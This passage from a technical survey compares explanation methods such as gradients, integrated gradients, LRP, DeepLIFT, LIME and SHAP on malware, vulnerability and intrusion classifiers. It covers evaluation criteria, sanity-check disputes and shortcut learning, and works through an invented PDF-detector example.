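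Deep learning software already calculates gradients to train networks, and it can produce an explanation with only one backward pass through the layers.

The invented PDF classifier, with score 0.1 + 0.3J + 0.1A + 0.4JA − 0.05N, has a gradient if its three features can take any value between 0 and 1. The score then changes at a rate of 0.3 + 0.4A for JavaScript, 0.1 + 0.4J for the opening action and −0.05 for the author name. In the flagged file, all three features are 1, so the rates are 0.7, 0.5 and −0.05. They add up to 1.15, although the file scores only 0.75 more than an empty one, because the gradient, like occlusion, counts the 0.4 for the combination twice.

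A gradient measures how quickly the score changes with a feature, which is different from how much the feature contributed to the score. For a harmless file with an opening action and an author name but no JavaScript, the gradient for JavaScript is still 0.7, because adding some would raise the score quickly. A developer might find that useful, but an analyst could easily take it to mean that the file contains JavaScript. A variant called gradient × input avoids this confusion by multiplying each gradient by the feature's value, so that absent features get zero.

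### Saturation

Gradients can also miss the main reason for a decision. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). If x is the number of JavaScript elements in a PDF, the score f(x) is 0 with none and 1 with one or more. In a file with two elements, the feature has saturated, meaning that a small change in x doesn't change the score. The gradient is therefore zero, even though the JavaScript is the only reason for the score.

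A detector whose score is close to 0 or 1 often shows a mild form of saturation. Many networks map their final result to the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid curve, whose slope is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. The smaller slope shrinks every feature's gradient by the same factor, so the features' ranking stays the same. Saturation deeper in the network is more harmful because it can reduce one important feature's gradient to almost zero without affecting the others.

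### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to pick a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and average the gradients on the way from there to the actual file:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here x is the file, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the file. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the two JavaScript elements gives the feature the full score of 1.

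On the path from an all-zero baseline to the flagged PDF, every feature equals α at each point. The gradient for JavaScript is 0.3 + 0.4α, which averages 0.5 over the path. The gradient for the opening action is 0.1 + 0.4α, which averages 0.3, and the gradient for the author name stays at −0.05. These averages sum to 0.75, the difference between the PDF's score and the baseline's. The values sum to the score difference for any network whose score is smooth almost everywhere.

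Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, and they advise developers to check the total. With their formula, four steps give 0.85 for the PDF and twenty give 0.77. A correct total shows that there were enough steps, but the baseline may still be a poor choice.

These are the same numbers that SHAP gave, because the classifier's only interaction is a product of two features. The two methods can disagree on other classifiers. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two features, whose values are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, because it is the smaller one along the whole path, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the methods somewhat subjective. Shrikumar,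 Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, regard giving one feature all the credit as misleading, because the score depends on both.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients mainly with axioms. One is that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same explanation, however they are built. They also argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four corrected versions of these claims.

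The axiom about identical networks guarantees less when features are yes/no. If we replace 0.4JA in the PDF classifier with 0.4J²A, all eight possible files keep their scores because J is always 0 or 1, but integrated gradients now gives JavaScript 0.57 and the opening action 0.23. The change comes entirely from points on the path where features have fractional values, such as J = 0.5. No real file has such values, so the classifier was never trained on them.

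### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the score and passes it back one layer at a time. The total must stay the same in all L layers:

Σᵢ rᵢ¹ = Σᵢ rᵢ² = … = Σᵢ rᵢᴸ

Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron with relevance 0.8 received 3 from one neighbour and 1 from another, it returns 0.6 and 0.2. A common version, which *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* sets out, is

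Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε · sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to neuron j. The small number ε prevents division by something close to zero, but some relevance leaks away. In the example, ε = 1 would lose a fifth of it. Warnecke and colleagues used 0.001 in their security tests.

This can be tried on the PDF classifier by replacing the product JA with a neuron that computes ReLU(J + A − 1). The neuron outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so every file keeps its score. For the flagged file, it accounts for 0.4 of the 0.85. Its input is the sum of 1 from JavaScript, 1 from the opening action and −1 from its constant. If constants also take a share, the neuron passes back 0.4 to JavaScript, 0.4 to the opening action and −0.4 to its constant. JavaScript ends up with 0.7 and the opening action with 0.5, as with the plain gradient. The shares add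 up to 0.85 only because the constants receive −0.35, which a list of features would not show. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original LRP rules, apart from adjustments like ε, match gradient × input up to a scaling factor.

DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, compares every neuron with its value for a reference input, which plays the same part as a baseline. The contributions C must add up to the change in the output t:

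Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt

With an all-zero reference, the ReLU neuron's input rises by 2, from −1 to 1, and its output rises by 1. Each unit of input therefore adds half a unit of output, so JavaScript and the opening action each get 0.2 from the neuron. The final values match those of integrated gradients, but computing them needs only one backward pass instead of dozens.

| Method | JavaScript | Opening action | Author name | Sum |
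|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 1.15 |
| LRP, with shares for constants | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 1.15 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| DeepLIFT, all-zero reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.75 |

DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which a feature exceeds 10, and zero otherwise. When the feature is 9.99, gradient × input assigns it 0. At 10.01, the method assigns 10.01 to the feature and −10 to the constant, although the output has risen by only 0.01, so two nearly identical files get very different explanations. DeepLIFT assigns the feature 0.01. However, DeepLIFT and LRP both break the axiom about identical networks, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

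### There is no empty program

A black image is an obvious baseline for photographs because it shows no objects and an image classifier normally gives it a score near zero. Security data rarely has an equivalent. A PDF with every feature at zero would have no pages and no bytes. A network connection needs packets, and a log entry needs fields to record anything. A developer could replace every instruction in a program with a no-op, which does nothing, but some exploits also contain long runs of no-ops, so a detector may not treat them as neutral.

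The choice of baseline matters as much as it did for SHAP. A feature with the same value in the file and the baseline always gets a score of zero. With the harmless LibreOffice document as the baseline, the flagged file's opening action again scores zero because both files have one.

Shrikumar and colleagues faced the same problem with DNA, where no blank sequence exists. They used the average frequencies of the four DNA letters as a reference, or shuffled each sequence several times and averaged the results. They suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" A developer who wants to know why the detector missed a piece of malware could compare it with a similar piece that the detector caught.

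### From numbers to words of code

Source code is also difficult to explain with gradients, because there are no values between function names such as "memmove" and "wmemset", so a gradient can't be computed for the names themselves. Networks that process code first turn each token (a name, number or symbol) into a list of numbers called an embedding. VulDeePecker, the detector of vulnerable source code that Warnecke and colleagues tested, takes 50 tokens at a time and represents each by 200 numbers. A gradient method therefore produces 10,000 relevance values, and Warnecke and colleagues add up the 200 values for each token to get its relevance.

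The sum preserves the total, but positive and negative values can cancel, so an influential token may appear unimportant. Warnecke and colleagues suspect that working on separate numbers puts these methods at a disadvantage against LIME, which switches whole tokens on and off. The usual baseline for text, an embedding of zeros, matches no real token, but Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers.

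Many networks that read text or code also calculate attention weights, which determine how much information the network takes from each token at a given step. These weights provide a ready-made but partial explanation, because a large weight does not show whether a token raised or lowered the score. They also leave out other routes that information can take. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in a recurrent network with attention, a token can also influence the output through the network's memory.

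### Who can run these methods

All four methods need the network's weights, which a SOC that buys its detector may not have. The vendor has them, and Warnecke and colleagues observe that standalone security systems often compute the prediction and the explanation in the same place. They recommend that commercial vendors supply the explanations, because customers would otherwise have to approximate the model from outside. A customer who relies on these explanations has to trust the vendor's choice of method and baseline.

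Even the owner of a classifier cannot always use gradients to explain it. The classifier in *EMBER2024* consists of decision trees, so its score changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Some related methods work only on networks designed for images.

### The randomisation tests and the dispute over them

An explanation method that uses a network's weights should give different explanations when the weights change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways on image classifiers. In the first test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the explanations before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its explanations with those for a network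 trained on the true labels.

Guided Backprop, which discards negative values during the backward pass, failed the test because it produced almost the same picture however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which builds on it, failed for the same reason. Their pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any classifier. The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from one of the network's last layers.

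The results for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. A bird's outline stayed visible in the explanation after they had randomised several blocks of the network. But when they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation with the original explanation dropped to zero almost immediately. In *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), two of the method's inventors had already objected to an earlier version of the work. They argued that most of the apparent similarity came from ignoring signs and the rest from black pixels. Black pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical image in the handwritten digits dataset, and integrated gradients with a black baseline always gives them a score of zero, so any two explanations agree on them. Tables of malware features could produce the same misleading similarity, because most apps have only a small fraction of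 the listed features.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned this test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In a picture of a single digit, the explanation of even a random network may highlight the digit, which is also the right answer. They therefore built tasks with known answers, such as pairs of photographs in which only one determines the label. On these tasks, Guided Backprop highlighted the correct photograph and clearly distinguished trained networks from random ones. They concluded that the original test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad.

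*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found two further faults in the randomisation test. An explanation made of pure noise scores very well, because two noisy pictures never look alike. The test also penalises explanations that stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised, although a faithful explanation should do so, because the lower layers still ignore the same parts of the image. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did badly on the randomisation test but beat the gradient and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues covered up the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the network's score.

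Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test with two new versions. The first averages explanations over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to reduce noise. The second randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the explanation becomes. On the second version, no explanation method was best on every task, and all fell well short of the ideal.

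Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges Binder and colleagues' objections and treats the test as a complementary check. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), the result depended heavily on which layers were randomised. Randomising one layer alone left a correlation of 0.92 with the original explanation, whereas randomising every layer from the top down to that one left 0.02. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a method must pass the test to count as an explanation, but may pass and still not be useful for the task. The requirement to pass should be treated with caution, because Binder and colleagues give evidence that a faithful method can appear to fail.

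Nobody knows the correct explanation for most real networks. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose checking whether different methods agree, but warn that the methods can all agree and still be wrong. In the PDF example, LRP agrees with the plain gradient, and DeepLIFT agrees with integrated gradients, because the two methods in each pair divide the 0.4 in the same way.

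## How well the methods score on security classifiers

Researchers have no known correct explanations to compare against, so they measure properties that a useful explanation should have. Warnecke and colleagues proposed six such criteria for security and used them to compare six explanation methods. The E-XAI study later applied all six criteria to three network-intrusion datasets, according to *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026).

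### The six criteria

| Criterion | What researchers measure | Need it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | The score left after removing the top k features (lower is better) | Developers and analysts want the features the classifier really used |
| Sparsity | How many relevance values lie close to zero (higher is better) | A triage analyst has time for a line or two |
| Completeness | Whether every possible input gets a usable explanation | Nobody should open an alert and find a blank |
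| Stability | The share of top features that two runs have in common | Two analysts who open the same alert should see the same reasons |
| Efficiency | Run time | An ordinary ticket takes 8 to 20 minutes in total |
| Robustness | Whether tampering can separate the explanation from the decision | Attackers choose what the classifier receives |

Descriptive accuracy is an indirect measure of fidelity. If an explanation ranks the right features first, removing them should quickly lower the score for the class c that the classifier originally chose:

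DAₖ(x, f) = f(x | x₁ = 0, …, xₖ = 0)_c

Here x₁ to xₖ are the k features that the explanation ranks highest. The flagged file in the invented PDF example scores 0.85. After removing the top-ranked feature, the score is 0.15 if the explanation ranks JavaScript first, 0.35 if it ranks the opening action first, and 0.90 if it ranks the author name first. Repeating this for larger k gives a curve, and the area under the curve summarises it.

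This test uses only the ranking of the features. The plain gradient gives the three features scores of 0.7, 0.5 and −0.05, and integrated gradients gives them 0.5, 0.3 and −0.05. The rankings are the same, so both methods get the same descriptive accuracy, although they assign different contributions to the opening action.

For sparsity, Warnecke and colleagues scale the relevance values to between −1 and 1, draw a histogram h of them, and calculate the "mass around zero":

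MAZ(r) = ∫₋ᵣʳ h(x) dx, for r from 0 to 1

Sparsity is measured using the share of features whose scaled relevance has an absolute value of at most r. The area under this curve, as r goes from 0 to 1, equals one minus the average absolute value. For the flagged PDF, the scaled values from integrated gradients are 1, 0.6 and −0.1, so the area is about 0.43. Explanations with hundreds of features score higher because most of the values are small. Methods can differ widely in sparsity. For one malicious Android app, LRP gave 14 instructions a scaled relevance above 0.2, while LEMNA did so for 2,048. But a method can also get a high sparsity score by picking a few meaningless features, so sparsity is worth little without descriptive accuracy.

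Stability compares the sets of top k features, Tᵢ and Tⱼ, from two runs on the same input:

IS(i, j) = |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| / k

Two top-10 lists that share three features score 0.3. How far this exceeds chance depends on the number of available features. Two lists drawn at random would score 0.07 on average with 135 features and 0.26 with 38.

The last three criteria have no formula. Warnecke and colleagues count a method as complete if it never returns a degenerate explanation, such as one that is all zeros. They call a method efficient if it doesn't delay an expert's usual work, but they don't set a limit in seconds.

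### The first benchmark

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four neural networks from earlier research: the Android malware detector Drebin+, a second Android detector that reads an app's bytecode, a PDF classifier, and VulDeePecker, which looks for vulnerable source code. The networks' accuracy ranged from 91% to 99%. The researchers removed features by setting them to zero, replacing an instruction with a no-op, or replacing a token with an embedding of zeros. The table gives averages over the four networks.

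| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Complete | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | No | 0.318 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | No | 0.306 | 175 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | No | 0.314 | 14.7 |
| Plain gradient | 0.600 | 0.867 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.041 |
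| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.069 |

Integrated gradients and LRP did best on average, and Warnecke and colleagues recommend them for security systems in general. But the scores differ greatly between classifiers. On PDFs, the plain gradient (0.213) scored about the same as integrated gradients (0.206), and LIME was only a little worse (0.257). On bytecode, only integrated gradients (0.499) and LRP (0.504) found instructions that mattered much. LEMNA scored 0.983 there, so removing the instructions it ranked highest hardly changed the network's output. On source code, LIME (0.571) did as well as integrated gradients (0.574), and the plain gradient did badly (0.856).

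LIME, SHAP and LEMNA did not reach a stability of 0.5 on any of the four networks, so on average fewer than half of the top features appeared again in a second run. Warnecke and colleagues found the lowest stability on bytecode, where two runs of LIME shared on average 1.7% of the top 50 instructions, which is less than one instruction.

LEMNA also took 686 seconds, about 11 minutes, to explain an average app from its bytecode. SHAP took 45 seconds, LIME 0.7 and integrated gradients 0.03. The figures for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA leave out the time needed to make and score the altered copies, so their real times are longer. Every method except LEMNA is probably fast enough for a single alert. Speed matters more to a developer who wants to explain a whole test set, since LEMNA would take about 190 hours to explain a thousand apps.

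A SOC without access to the network's weights cannot use the three methods with the best scores. Warnecke and colleagues recommend LIME in this case, because it beat SHAP and LEMNA on descriptive accuracy, sparsity and speed. They warn that LIME may need several runs and will fail on some inputs. The benchmark covers only neural networks, so it has no scores for detectors made of decision trees, such as the one in *EMBER2024*. Gradient methods don't work on decision trees.

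The table omits robustness because Warnecke and colleagues assessed it from published attacks, not their own experiments. Those attacks show that someone can tamper with an input so that the explanation gives an analyst reasons the classifier did not use. Every method except LEMNA had been successfully attacked, and nobody had tried to attack LEMNA. No method came with a general guarantee of robustness, and no strong defence had been established. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that most of the methods should not be used in an unsafe environment, which is hard to reconcile with recommending two of them for security. Even a perfectly stable method may not be robust, because stability tests use inputs that nobody has tampered with.

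### Measurements from 2026

Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) measured the existing methods again in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* to compare them with XSEC, their own self-explaining network. They used five datasets with 38 to 135 features each. To test stability, they ran each method with two random seeds and compared the top ten features. The last column of the table gives the overlap expected between two randomly drawn lists.

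| Dataset | Features | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 135 | 0.116 | 0.170 | 0.381 | 0.07 |
| Windows malware families | 100 | 0.192 | 0.229 | Does not apply | 0.10 |
| Network intrusion | 39 | 0.419 | 0.532 | 0.740 | 0.26 |
| Phishing websites | 38 | 0.559 | 0.771 | 0.704 | 0.26 |

Integrated gradients, the plain gradient and occlusion scored 1.0 on every dataset. LEMNA has no result for Windows malware because it can't handle more than two classes.

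On PDFs, LIME's top ten features were barely more repeatable than a random list. An analyst who ran LIME twice would usually see about one feature in both lists. Scores are higher for phishing websites partly because there are fewer features to choose from, but SHAP's score of 0.771 is still far above chance.

Warnecke and colleagues got stability scores of 0.454 for LIME and 0.320 for SHAP on what appears to be the same collection of PDFs. They converted the features to yes/no values, whereas Shreekumar and colleagues rescaled the numbers, and the two teams trained different networks. Either difference could explain the gap in scores. A stability score therefore applies to a method with particular settings and a particular classifier, so a SOC cannot assume it will get the same score.

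Explaining the roughly 2,000 files in the PDF test set, one at a time on a laptop, took 194 seconds with LIME, 402 with SHAP and 11 with integrated gradients. LEMNA took 2,297 seconds, a little over one second per file. These times are short enough for triage. xNIDS, a method designed for network intrusion detection, was the slowest, taking about two hours on the network-intrusion test set.

The sparsity results of Shreekumar and colleagues contradict the earlier benchmark by Warnecke and colleagues. On PDFs, the earlier study found integrated gradients (0.858) sparser than LEMNA (0.727) and SHAP (0.716), while the later one found it less sparse (0.904) than LEMNA (0.970) and SHAP (0.942). LEMNA had the lowest average sparsity in the earlier study but the highest score of any method on three datasets in the later one. Shreekumar and colleagues also found that the sparsest methods generally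 did worse on fidelity, so high sparsity is not necessarily an advantage.

They measured fidelity with three tests:

- **Deduction:** scramble the top features and keep the rest. The decision should change.
- **Synthetic:** keep the top features and scramble the rest. The decision should stay the same.
- **Augmentation:** copy the top features into an item from another class. That item should switch class.

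Occlusion did best on the deduction test, while XSEC led the synthetic test on three of the five datasets. The invented PDF classifier helps show why the tests can disagree. It flags a file only if the file has both JavaScript and an opening action. Suppose an explanation of the flagged file names JavaScript as the one important feature. The explanation passes the deduction test because removing the JavaScript clears the file. But if we keep the JavaScript and scramble the other two features, the classifier flags the result only when it happens to have an opening action. Copying the JavaScript into a harmless file also gets that file flagged only if it already has an opening action.

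### Two cases with expert reviewers

Scores like these don't measure whether a security expert would find the explanations sensible. Bhusal and colleagues combined measurements with interviews of two experts, one for a log-analysis case and one for a PDF case. Both had more than ten years of experience.

The first case used DeepLog, a neural network that reads ten log events and predicts the next one. An unexpected next event counts as an anomaly. Bhusal and colleagues trained it on logs from a cluster of 200 machines and explained its output for one anomalous sequence. The plain gradient, gradient × input and DeepLIFT gave the most weight to the first event, a machine starting to receive a block of data. Integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion gave the most weight to a different event, the shutdown of a process that acknowledges data packets. Several methods gave the first event a negative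 value, which marks it as evidence against an anomaly.

The expert knew these logs well but had never used explanation methods and needed help with the colour coding. They thought the shutdown event should have come first and were surprised to see the first event highlighted. They also wanted a confidence level for each method, because they could not tell which to use without one. Bhusal and colleagues rated the explanations low for coherence (agreement with the expert's knowledge) and actionability (usefulness for deciding what to do).

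In the second case, a network trained on the 135 PDF features reached 99.6% accuracy. Each of eight explanation methods was then used to list the ten most relevant features. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT produced identical lists, headed by the average position of the images in the file. SHAP's list shared six features with theirs, while LIME's and occlusion's each shared only one. LIME's list began with the number of JavaScript elements, and occlusion's began with the time zone of the creation date.

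This expert, who builds malware defences, said they would use only the methods that put image positions first. That rules out LIME, which emphasised JavaScript, even though JavaScript is a much better known sign of a malicious PDF. The expert was interested that SHAP picked out a feature of the author field they had not considered, but wanted real examples and a reason in words for each feature. The ratings were medium for coherence and low to medium for actionability.

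Each case had only one reviewer, so another expert could easily have reversed the preferences. The interviews also did not measure fidelity. The log expert judged which event ought to matter, but DeepLog may have relied on the first event, in which case the explanation was right and the expert had found a fault in the network. The need for guidance and the wish for examples are probably more general, since practitioners in larger interview studies made similar requests.

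### How much the methods disagree

Explanation methods often disagree about which features matter. Warnecke and colleagues compared the top features from six methods and found considerable differences on all four networks they tested. In one example, a program copies 100 characters into a space meant for 50. Integrated gradients highlighted "wmemset", which fills the source text, as a reason for calling the code vulnerable. LIME highlighted "memmove", which does the copying, and marked "wmemset" as evidence against a vulnerability. Yet the two methods had almost the same average descriptive accuracy on source code, so a developer could not use that score to choose between them.

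In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the feature rankings from LIME and SHAP for the same network had a correlation of −0.137, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed closely, with correlations above 0.91 on three datasets. But they explained the same network and used reference inputs chosen by the same rule, so the paper treats the agreement as a sign of similar settings and not as an independent check.

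The methods calculate different things, so some disagreement is expected. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median correlation between supposedly interchangeable methods was below 0.5. They argue that a difference means little until someone has checked the settings. The developer should first check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. The next step is to compare the baselines and the rules for filling in missing features, and then to estimate each method's sampling error with a longer run. If the methods still differ after these checks, the disagreement is substantive.

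A triage analyst will not have time for this. The vendor or the SOC's engineers would have to do it and choose one method with fixed settings before they put an explanation on the screen.

### Why a good score can mislead

Most fidelity tests remove features, which creates the same impossible files that cause problems for LIME and SHAP. If a tester sets 25 features of a PDF to zero, the network's score may drop sharply because those features mattered, or because the altered file is unlike anything in the training data. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, reduce this problem by masking at most 15% of an image's pixels. This keeps the image closer to a normal one but leaves most of the explanation untested.

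Another remedy is to retrain the classifier without the top features. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) defines descriptive accuracy this way, so its scores are not comparable with those of Warnecke and colleagues. Gevaert and colleagues object that retraining produces a different model, which can use other features. If a developer removes one of the PDF classifier's two JavaScript counts and retrains, the new classifier can rely on the other. Accuracy will hardly fall, so an explanation that correctly listed the removed count will look wrong.

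Harmless files are a further problem for descriptive accuracy. In the invented example, a file with an opening action and an author name but no JavaScript scores 0.15, or 0.85 for "harmless". Whichever features we remove, the "harmless" score never falls below 0.80. No explanation of this file, however faithful, can get a good descriptive accuracy, because the reason for the decision is a feature the file lacks.

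Which method scores best can also depend on the metric. Bhusal and colleagues calculated eight metrics and found that occlusion did well on faithfulness (0.676, against 0.217 for LIME and 0.171 for SHAP), although they judged its explanations poor. This faithfulness metric measures whether relevance values rise and fall with the change in the classifier's output when features are modified. Occlusion has an advantage here because it calculates its relevance values from almost the same changes. It probably has the same advantage in the deduction test, where it also scored best.

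Gevaert and colleagues studied this more broadly, with 14 methods on eight image datasets. Most of their metrics correlated only weakly with each other, which suggests that they measure different properties. The best method also depended on the dataset. By most metrics, DeepSHAP, a slower relative of DeepLIFT, scored better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of images in a large photograph collection, but worse on most images of handwritten digits. In a smaller test on four tabular datasets, including one of spam emails, the correlations between metrics again varied strongly between datasets. Gevaert and colleagues advise developers to test methods on their own data instead of relying on published rankings.

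*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) scored four explanation methods on 2,000 alerts. DeepLIFT beat SHAP on faithfulness and four other measures. SHAP beat integrated gradients on faithfulness, whereas Warnecke and colleagues found that integrated gradients beat SHAP on descriptive accuracy.

 

A perfect stability score doesn't prove fidelity either. In *Extending XReason* (2025), SHAP gave identical explanations on repeated runs of an intrusion detector, and LIME never did. This differs from SHAP's results in the earlier benchmarks, perhaps because the paper used a version or settings without random sampling. The paper also compared both methods with a formal one, which derives its explanations from the model by logic. The average rank correlation with the formal method was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, so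 SHAP came no closer despite being repeatable. These low correlations count against SHAP and LIME only if the formal method defines importance correctly.

In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) tested SHAP on Windows malware detectors made of decision trees. They added exact copies of existing features, which gave the detector no new information and left its accuracy unchanged. When they copied 20 features once each, the originals lost 49.5% of their SHAP credit, close to the half that theory predicts. With another kind of tree model, the losses were erratic: some groups of features lost more than 80% of their credit, and others occasionally gained.

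Mohseni and colleagues blame SHAP, because they describe the detector as fixed. But a tree model can only use a copied feature if the copy was there during training, so the new trees may have relied on some of the copies, in which case SHAP described them correctly. The result is still a problem for an analyst, who would see an important feature drop down the list because a developer added a redundant column. A stability test would not reveal this, since SHAP can give the same explanation every time it is run on a given version of the detector.

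## Using explanations to find classifiers that learned the wrong thing

An explanation can score well on fidelity even when the features it lists have nothing to do with security. Such an explanation can show developers and auditors a shortcut the classifier learned from its training data.

### How a shortcut gets past testing

Suppose a developer collects harmless PDFs from an American office, where most pages are US letter size, and malicious ones from a European archive, where most are A4. Page size then predicts the label almost perfectly. The developer shuffles the files, trains a classifier on three quarters of them and tests it on the rest. Both parts contain the same pattern, so a classifier that checks only page size passes the test. But it would flag nearly every harmless file at a German company, because A4 is the standard size there.

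Test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will work on other data. Files that don't fit these correlations are rare in both sets, so mistakes on them barely change the average.

Network security classifiers are especially prone to learning the wrong thing. Companies rarely share real traffic, for privacy and commercial reasons, so researchers often rely on attacks staged in a small laboratory network. A classifier trained on this data can learn to rely on anything peculiar to the laboratory instead of on signs of an attack.

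### Shortcuts in malware and vulnerability detectors

Warnecke and colleagues read explanations of the four neural networks in their benchmark. In the PDF classifier, which was 99.4% accurate, the two features that count JavaScript elements dominated the explanations of malicious files. JavaScript appears in 88% of the malicious files in the dataset and 6% of the benign ones. Half the files are malicious, so a rule that flagged every PDF with JavaScript would classify 91% of the dataset correctly. JavaScript is a real warning sign, so the network did not learn a pure shortcut, but an attacker could evade it by disguising the script or not using JavaScript.

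Other features in the explanations are harder to justify, such as the number of US-letter-sized boxes and the number of trailer sections, which Warnecke and colleagues consider artefacts of the dataset. Fonts were among the main signs of a benign file. They appeared in 98.4% of benign files and 20.8% of malicious files, but an attacker could easily add one.

The list of top features also needs checking, because it includes the average page position as a sign of malware. Every file has a page position and the network received only yes/no values, so this feature had the same value for every file and cannot have helped the network tell the classes apart. It probably ranks highly because integrated gradients compared each file with a baseline of zeros. Comparing how often a feature occurs in each class is a quick way to catch such cases.

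The Android detector Drebin+ treated a touchscreen, a launcher entry and permission to use the internet as signs that an app was safe, even though all three are also common in malicious apps. The features it used to recognise malware made more sense. One was permission to send text messages, which the FakeInstaller malware uses to secretly text premium numbers.

Explanations of VulDeePecker, which detects vulnerabilities in source code, highlighted many semicolons, brackets and equals signs. The network's 50-token limit can also cut off essential code. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that the network probably overfits, meaning it learned details of its training examples that do not apply to other code.

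The paper reports artefacts in all four systems, but the features it describes for the fourth, which reads Android bytecode, match real malicious behaviour. For the GoldDream malware, the explanations highlighted the code that intercepts text messages and calls. Explanations can therefore provide evidence that a classifier learned the right thing as well as the wrong thing, although a network that recognises code shared by one malware family may still miss a new family.

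### Why a shortcut can persuade an analyst

Every internet packet carries a time-to-live, a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets expire. Its value depends on the sender's settings and the packet's route rather than on whether the sender is malicious. In the network-intrusion dataset that Shreekumar and colleagues used, most benign connections have a minimum time-to-live of 31, while malicious ones often have higher values, such as 254. They state that this pattern is specific to the dataset.

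Their network, XSEC, ranked the feature among the top three for one benign and one malicious connection. They present this as a merit because the feature separates the classes. LIME and SHAP ranked it between 8th and 31st, but they explained a different network, which may have relied on the feature less.

An analyst would have little reason to object to the explanation "minimum time-to-live: 254", which is short, names a real technical property of the connection, and would appear in alert after alert. If the classifier does rely on this value, the explanation is also faithful, and the verdict is nearly always right on test data from the same source. But XSEC flagged a benign connection with a value of 254 and passed a malicious one with a low value. An attacker who controls the sending machine can also change the starting value.

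People can also read a sensible reason into an explanation. In one VulDeePecker example, the highlighted tokens INT0 and INT1 stand for the sizes 50 and 100. An analyst who knows the original code would naturally conclude that the network had detected a buffer that was too small. But preprocessing had replaced the numbers with these placeholders, so the network never received the sizes.

### Trustee: imitating a classifier with a small tree

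Going through explanations one at a time is slow, and the sample may be misleading. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, present Trustee, which builds a small decision tree as a surrogate for the whole classifier:

1. Label the training data with the classifier's own decisions.
2. Train a tree on a random sample, typically 30% of the data.
3. Find items that the tree and the classifier label differently, and add them to the data again with the classifier's label.
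4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 50 times, and keep the tree that agrees best with the classifier.
5. Cut the tree down to the few branches that cover the most items.
6. Repeat the whole procedure, typically ten times, and choose the tree that agrees best with the others.

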